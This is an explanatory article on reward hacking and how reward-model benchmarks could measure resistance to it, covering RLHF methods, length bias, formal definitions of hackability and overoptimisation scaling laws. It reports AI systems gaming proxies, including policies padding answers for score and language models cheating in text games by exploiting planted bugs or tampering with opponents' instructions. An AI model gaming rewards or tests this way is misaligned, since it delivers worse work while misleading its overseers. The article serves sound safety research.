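# Resistance to reward hacking as a property that reward-model benchmarks should measure

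## Reward models, how they are used, and how they are graded

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers of large language models use these scores in the later stages of training, when a model already produces fluent text but its answers still need to be made useful. People could in principle score every answer, but one training run can require tens of thousands of scores or more, and a reward model computes them automatically.

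The *policy* is the language model that developers are training or drawing answers from. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The *true reward* is the quality that developers actually want. No one can write it down exactly, so training raises a *proxy reward* instead, which here is the reward model's score. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for a rise in the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

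Reward hacking is older than chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on formulas that count the words a machine's text shares with a human reference, and the systems learned to produce disfluent sentences that scored well (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). In a parallel line of work, which began in 2017 with games and robotics, researchers trained systems on a reward learned from human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to summaries, and its recipe became the pattern for what researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

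### Learning a score from pairs

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They collected 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number.

The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

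$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A response that is 1 point ahead has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and one that is 2 points ahead has a probability of 88%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response is 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it is 1 point behind, and training makes a larger correction in the second case.

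The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 means little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero by shifting the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Scores from different reward models also do not share a scale.

The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. A problem that is harder to fix is that the loss falls whenever the model learns a feature that helps predict the labellers' choices, even if that feature was not the reason for them. If careful answers in the data also tend to be long, the model will partly use length to predict which answer labellers chose.

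### Selecting, reinforcing and labelling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-K selection, also known as best-of-n, in which the policy generates K responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring response is kept. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 16 candidates per prompt when comparing 113 reward models. Selection does not change the policy's parameters, so it can only pick out responses that the policy could already produce, although with a large K these may be rare ones. Developers can also keep the top-scoring responses for further training.

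Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. PPO limits how much the policy changes at each step. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer, related algorithm, draws several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above their group's average.

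*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that, without a restraint, this loop can end in nonsensical text with a high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. They estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy, dividing each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 0 nats, the policy has not changed. At 1 nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as probable as before, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times.

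In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the full reward for a response is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the policy at the start, and $\beta$ the price of moving away. Malik and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main PPO runs. At that price, a response that has become 22,000 times as probable loses half a point of score. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind in the reward model's own training data. The second reason concedes that the scores may be unreliable further out.

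Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the reinforcement-learning loop. It trains the policy on pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and its loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as above. In place of a reward model's score stands a quantity that comes from the policy itself:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

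Training raises this quantity for the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL constraint is implicit and needs no separate term, because the formula includes the starting policy. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO scores new responses from the policy throughout training, whereas DPO uses an existing set of responses and avoids generating text during training, which is slow.

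DPO needs no separate reward model when people have labelled the pairs, but a reward model can also do the labelling. In an experiment in *BEACON* (2025), the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. DPO then trains on the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the dispreferred one. Any error in the scores enters the training data as if it were a human preference.

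### Long answers as an example

Length bias is probably the easiest flaw to picture. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. This is sometimes for good reason, since a longer answer may contain more information. But a reward model trained on such choices will tend to reward length as well as content. The policy can then raise its score by adding words, which is much easier than improving the answer.

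Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in score came from longer answers. They ran PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a collection of open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 230. To hold length roughly constant, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the total gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit at the start. The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, the figure was 15%.

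They also tried PPO without a learned reward model, using a reward based only on how close an answer's length was to a target. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges may themselves have favoured length, so this is weak evidence about quality, but it is better evidence that the learned reward model added little to a reward based on length alone.

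Those models were small by present standards and trained with older reward models, but the problem persists with newer ones. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring reward model in Malik and colleagues' table. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, which was not corrected for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. But its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1 to 33.9, while its answers there grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

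The larger policy improved on both measures, so the longer answers were not always worse. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward that shrank as answers grew longer. Both policies did at least as well on both measures as they had under ordinary GRPO, and their answers were much closer to their original length, which suggests that most of the extra text had been padding.

Reward models' length bias can also run in either direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a correct answer, a padded version of the correct answer and an incorrect answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the other two kinds fewer than 190. Padding significantly changed how often each of the five models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. An older model favoured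 padding, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they scored some short incorrect answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

The Skywork model that Li and colleagues used was one of the five. Newer reward models tend to mark down padded mathematics, but when a policy was trained against this one, its answers to chat prompts doubled in length. The two experiments involve different tasks and do not contradict each other, but a bias found on one set of responses may poorly predict the effect of training on another.

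### Grading a reward model

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people assess the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the gold standard but notes that a full run is too expensive to use as a routine test. Most developers need a cheaper test, such as a preference benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and responses with a known better response for each prompt.

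*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) set the format that many later benchmarks adopted. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. The core set has 2,985 items in four sections.

| Section | Items | Typical chosen response | Typical rejected response |
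|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a stronger model | Answer from a weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer to the question | Well-written answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a dangerous request | Compliance with it |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or solution | Version with a bug or an error |

In other Safety items, the request is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the chosen response answers it. In the Reasoning section, the two pieces of code often differ by only a token or two. The best reward model in the 2024 results scored 89.0 overall, a score that also includes older test sets at half weight.

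The share of items that a reward model wins is its *ranking accuracy*. The definition extends to items with several worse responses. In the form that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives, an item counts only if the better response outscores every one of the others. For a set $S$ of items, each with a better response $y^+$ and worse responses $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_m$, this is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\, r(x,y^+) > \max_{j}\, r(x,y^-_j) \right]$$

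where the bracket is worth 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random scores win one item in $m+1$, i.e., 50% with one rejected response and 25% with three, the format of RewardBench 2. Ranking accuracy is the main measure in use for reward models, largely because it asks so little of the person who builds the test. One has to know which response is better, and never by how much. For the same reason it ignores the size of the gaps, and a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by five.

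Lambert and colleagues called it a crucial next step to find out whether RewardBench scores correlate with usefulness in RLHF. They might not, because the benchmark's responses came from people and from models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Alpaca, and nobody had optimised them against the reward model under test.

Training produces different kinds of responses. In the chat experiments of Li and colleagues, the Skywork reward model scored more than 50,000 responses over 400 training steps, and each step made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that strong optimisation moves a policy towards responses that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where high scores are least likely to reflect real quality. A reward model could therefore rank every pair in a benchmark correctly and still give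 its highest scores to a kind of bad response that is absent from the benchmark and that a policy produces only after many training steps. Can a fixed set of responses, written before that training, reveal such a weakness?

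## What it means for a reward model to be hackable or robust

An answer depends on what exactly counts as a weakness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, here the true reward $r$ and the proxy reward $\hat r$, by how they rank policies. The value of a policy is the average reward that it earns. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, this is

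$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{r}(\pi) < J_{r}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat r}(\pi) > J_{\hat r}(\pi')$$

and otherwise they are *unhackable*. Hackability thus means that some switch of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. A tie on either side does not count. The definition is silent on whether training would ever make the switch. Skalse and colleagues left the optimiser out on purpose, because no one can reliably predict the path that reinforcement learning takes.

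Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Each policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms chosen.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) against bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) |
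| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) against kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) |

The last row matters for benchmarks because a proxy can rank responses perfectly and still be hackable. Suppose each room is a prompt, and "clean" and "do not clean" are the two possible responses. The proxy gives the better response the higher reward in all three rooms, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. The pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable because a policy's value is the sum of its rewards across rooms, and the proxy gets the sizes of those rewards wrong.

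### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but a language model samples its responses, so its policies include every probability distribution over them. If the robot can also act randomly, the first row of the table becomes hackable. For example, one policy could always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. Their proxy values are 1 and 0.9, and their true values are 1 and 1.9.

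Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value).

This holds because value is linear in the probabilities, so an even mix of two policies has the average of their values. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial, the two must share a best policy, since otherwise the best policy under each would form a reversed pair. By the same argument, they share a worst policy. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true value as a mix of the best and worst policies with some share $\alpha$ of the best, and the same proxy value as a mix with some share $\beta$ of the best. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, a mix with a share halfway between them has a higher true value than $\pi$ and a lower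 proxy value, which is a reversal. If $\alpha$ is larger, that mix has a lower true value and a higher proxy value, which is also a reversal. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and the proxy can differ from the true reward only by a constant shift and a change of scale.

For a reward model, this is a very demanding standard. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt is harmless, and the Bradley–Terry model allows it, but the relative sizes of all the gaps between scores must be right, both within prompts and between them. Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result with an argument that is easier to picture. At any policy, each reward has a direction of change that raises it fastest. Unless the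 two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other.

Non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards can be unhackable on a finite set of policies, as with the eight cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set, every reward function has some unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to their statement by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line, meaning that they must not all be mixes along a single direction. Any two policies lie on a line, and two non-trivial rewards must rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that a particular trained proxy is suitable.

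### A perfect ranking that is still hackable

The smallest case of the problem has one prompt and three answers. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.2 and 0. All three pairs are in the right order, so ranking accuracy is perfect. A policy that always answers B has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0.2. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. The reward model is hackable because it scores B so low that switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value while lowering the true value.

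It is debatable whether this reward model should be called hackable, because it still gives its highest score to A, the best answer, and some common ways of optimising would never make the bad switch. If the starting policy gives A and C 10% of the time each and B 80% of the time, its true value is 0.58, and best-of-4 selection raises that to about 0.74. Increasing K in best-of-K selection only moves probability towards answers the proxy ranks higher, and since that ranking is correct, the true value cannot fall. The same is true of the policy that exactly maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty, however weak the penalty.

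Whether the definition is too strict depends on which policies training can reach, and the answer changes if the policy cannot produce A at will. Suppose the prompt is a hard mathematics problem, A is a correct full solution, B is a sound partial answer, and C is a full solution with a fatal error. A policy whose full solutions are right half the time cannot choose A over C. It can only choose between attempting a full solution and giving the partial answer. Training on this proxy teaches it to attempt the full solution, which lowers the average true value from 0.6 to 0.5.

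Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. Optimisation is unlikely to find such behaviour; their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to arise in training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a similar tolerance for learned models of an environment, where a reversal counts only if the gaps in proxy and true reward both exceed a chosen $\varepsilon$. In the example with three answers, the worst case is a mix of 40% A and 60% C, which beats B by 0.2 on the proxy and loses to it by 0.2 on the true reward, so the reward model passes at any tolerance of 0.2 or more.

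### Ending below the starting point

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a different definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under familiar behaviour, so the definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the actions of a reference policy, which in RLHF is the policy before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

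One example of reward hacking comes from a simulated motorway on which some of the cars are autonomous. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when the cars drive as humans do. Cars trained on average speed learned to block an on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars behind them never got on. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. In a language-model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

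The two definitions can disagree. The three-answer example is hackable for Skalse and colleagues but not for Laidlaw and colleagues. If the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.90, and optimizing the proxy leads the policy to always give A, which raises the true reward from 0.53 to 1. A proxy that is the true reward with its sign reversed is maximally hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count it as a proxy at all, which seems right, since nobody would be misled into using it. A more troubling case is a run in which the true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6 as the proxy reward keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because the policy ends above its starting point, even though it has lost a third of its peak true reward.

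Only the newer definition counts a reward model as hackable if it gives every response to an easy prompt the same high score and every response to a hard prompt the same low one. Its scores correlate with quality across prompts, but every policy has the same proxy value, so even a bad policy counts as optimal. Skalse and colleagues' definition treats this proxy as trivial and hence unhackable. Neither label reflects that the reward model is useless for choosing between responses.

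Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of policies to compare. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) apply the older definition to just two policies, the proxy's optimum and the reference policy. The test is then whether moving from the reference policy to the proxy's optimum lowers the true reward, which is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' test. Both definitions leave out how far optimisation has gone, and in practice nobody trains a language model all the way to the proxy's optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines hacking by the amount of optimisation. Its *hacking threshold* is the setting, such as the K in best-of-K, beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises, so a policy can count as hacking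 even if its true reward is no lower than when it started.

### Robust to what, and from where

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows why the amount matters with a worked example. The example has five possible answers, and the reward model badly overrates the two rarest.

| Answer | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
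| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |

A benchmark made of answers a, b and c, which are 96% of what the starting policy produces, would give this reward model perfect ranking accuracy. Its correlation with the true reward under the starting policy is 0.93. Best-of-K selection then has these results:

| K | 1 | 8 | 64 | 100 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
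| Average proxy reward | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Using the reward model to select from 8 samples more than doubles the quality of the answers, but using it to select from 100 makes them slightly worse than no selection. The hacking threshold is 8 samples, whereas by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking begins only somewhere between 64 and 100.

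The outcome depends just as much on the starting policy. If that policy never produced d or e, selection would settle on c, the best answer, and no value of K would do harm. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related problem in small control tasks, where a reward learned alongside one policy could fail to train a new policy from scratch. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can separate one language model's likely responses well but give another's nearly equal scores, so the second model barely learns. A reward model may therefore look safe with a particular policy only because it has little effect on that policy.

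The optimiser also matters. Wahi compared selection with stand-ins for two other methods. Under an idealised version of training with a KL penalty, true reward peaked at about 0.67 and fell to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tried. Under the stand-in for rewriting the prompt, which could shift the answers only by a limited amount, true reward ended at 0.60. The overrated answers d and e became much more common, but the limit prevented the ​model from producing only e. The limit gave no protection when the reward model instead overrated a, the most common answer. True reward then fell from the start under all three methods, and ended at 0.04 with the rewritten prompt.

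KL divergence isn't a sufficient measure either, because it also matters whether the optimiser moves towards the reward model's errors. In another of Wahi's examples, three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, but the proxy scores one of them 1. If a policy moves 0.28 nats away from that answer, the proxy overstates its value by 0.15, whereas if it moves only 0.013 nats towards the answer, the proxy overstates its value by 0.40.

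Robustness is therefore relative to a starting policy, an optimiser and an amount of optimisation. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that a given optimiser produces from $\pi_0$ after an amount $b$ of optimisation, which may be measured by K in best-of-K, training steps or KL divergence. A reward model is robust up to $B$ if $J_r(\pi_b)$ never falls as $b$ grows from its starting value to $B$. The reward model in the table is robust up to 8 under best-of-K from that starting policy, but no single value describes its robustness across all starting policies and optimisers. The definition must be paired with a requirement that the policy improve, because a reward model that gives every response the same score would satisfy it for any $B$.

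Experiments show the same dependence. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a proxy reward without a penalty, its score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a well-chosen KL penalty, training on the same proxy raised the score to 16.81. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used human-style preferences to repair faulty rewards in simulated control tasks, then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The extra training improved the policy in a pandemic simulation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, performance was near-optimal at first and then deteriorated, so the repaired reward was robust for the length of training used during the repair but not for much longer.

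### Two neighbouring properties

"Robust" often has another meaning in work on reward models: a response's score stays the same when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Tests that reword responses measure this directly. This property overlaps with resistance to optimisation, since a policy may learn to pad its responses if the reward model scores padding highly, but neither property implies the other. A reward model could give every paraphrase of a false claim the same score, and that score could be far too high. Another could fail the rewording test because it adds a small bonus for bullet points. A policy might get that bonus by changing only the format of its answers, which would not make them any worse.

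"Reward hacking" can also refer to a policy cheating when it has the opportunity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting opportunities to cheat in text-based games. The language model playing a game could also browse a mock file system, which might contain the solution, game code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions. Software recorded whenever a model exploited one of these, so no human or AI judge had to decide what counted as cheating. The *hack rate* is the share of runs in which the model cheated at least once.

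Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the planted bug in 34.8% of runs but tampered with an opponent's instructions in 3.8%. In separate tests with five models, most cheated more as the games became harder. Explicitly banning cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Roth and colleagues compared policies on a fixed set of flaws, whereas a reward-model benchmark compares reward models on a fixed set of responses. Their test also involves no optimisation, because the models' parameters don't change, so a low hack rate is weak evidence about what a policy will do after training on a flawed reward model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for the score, so a policy can learn an exploit even if it had no prior tendency to look for one.

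## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

Finding out how much optimisation a reward model can withstand requires measuring true reward at many points along the way, which would take far too many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a *gold reward model*, a strong 6-billion-parameter model whose scores stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

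On average, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. The curves took a simple form when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, the two laws that Gao and colleagues fitted are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

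In the first law, $\alpha$ is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the method, so they have to be fitted again whenever either changes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit. The reinforcement learning law is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

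### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ under best-of-n selection. The gold score is then $d - 0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d = 2$ (4 nats) and is back to zero at $d = 4$ (16 nats). The usual formula for converting n into KL divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
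| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen samples, and the decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact if every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is typical of long answers. But if a policy can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

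The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, and this kind of experiment can't detect errors that the two models share.

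### What moves the curve

Larger proxies were more robust. For both methods $\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, and for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so almost all of the benefit came from a later and gentler decline. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data made a difference to the gold score, but training four times on the same data did not.

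Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. This is encouraging for benchmarks that score reward models on fixed responses, since held-out loss is measured that way too. But all of these proxies shared one architecture and learned from one gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of error, which may not be true of reward models from different developers.

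Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, having started from a higher score, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell, and here size did matter, with the smallest policy deteriorating soonest. The two results are compatible because a DPO policy supplies its own implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in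 $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithmic form of the curve.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not make the proxy safer to optimise. The policy stopped at a smaller KL divergence, with the same gold score as an unpenalised policy at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. It fits Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, in which a well-chosen penalty turned a harmful run into a mildly helpful one, because stopping before the decline would also have done that.

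Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, and also more before that score fell again. The same divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and its effect can vary even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training runs in which a 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at KL divergences that did not cause severe overoptimisation in a smaller and a larger one. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

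Developers can also delay the peak by collecting new labels on the current policy's responses and training a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues' law implies that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two should then help as much as going from two to four. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, most when each new reward model was trained on labels from all rounds so far. For most variants the gains tapered off after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

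### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

The simplest explanation for the hump would be that reward models are noisy. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with it. Selecting for a high total then selects partly for lucky errors, an effect known as *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both normally distributed, the average true reward of responses with proxy score $\hat x$ is

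$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error has the same variance as the true reward, the fraction is one half, so a gain of 2 points on the proxy brings 1 point of true reward. If the error has three times the variance, the fraction is one quarter, and the same gain brings half a point. The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions more proxy reward always means more true reward, however noisy the proxy is.

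Gao and colleagues concluded that something else caused the decline. They expected it to be mainly *extremal Goodhart*, in which the score stops tracking quality on responses unlike the reward model's training data. Length bias in very long answers would be an example. On this reading, regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and extremal Goodhart explains most of $\beta$. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

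### Rare, very large errors

The formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

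If the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, scores above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original policy. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses achieves the same gain at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all of its responses are unchanged, so if the huge scores come from errors in the proxy, its true reward is no better than before. Because the divergence is so small, a KL penalty does almost nothing to discourage this policy.

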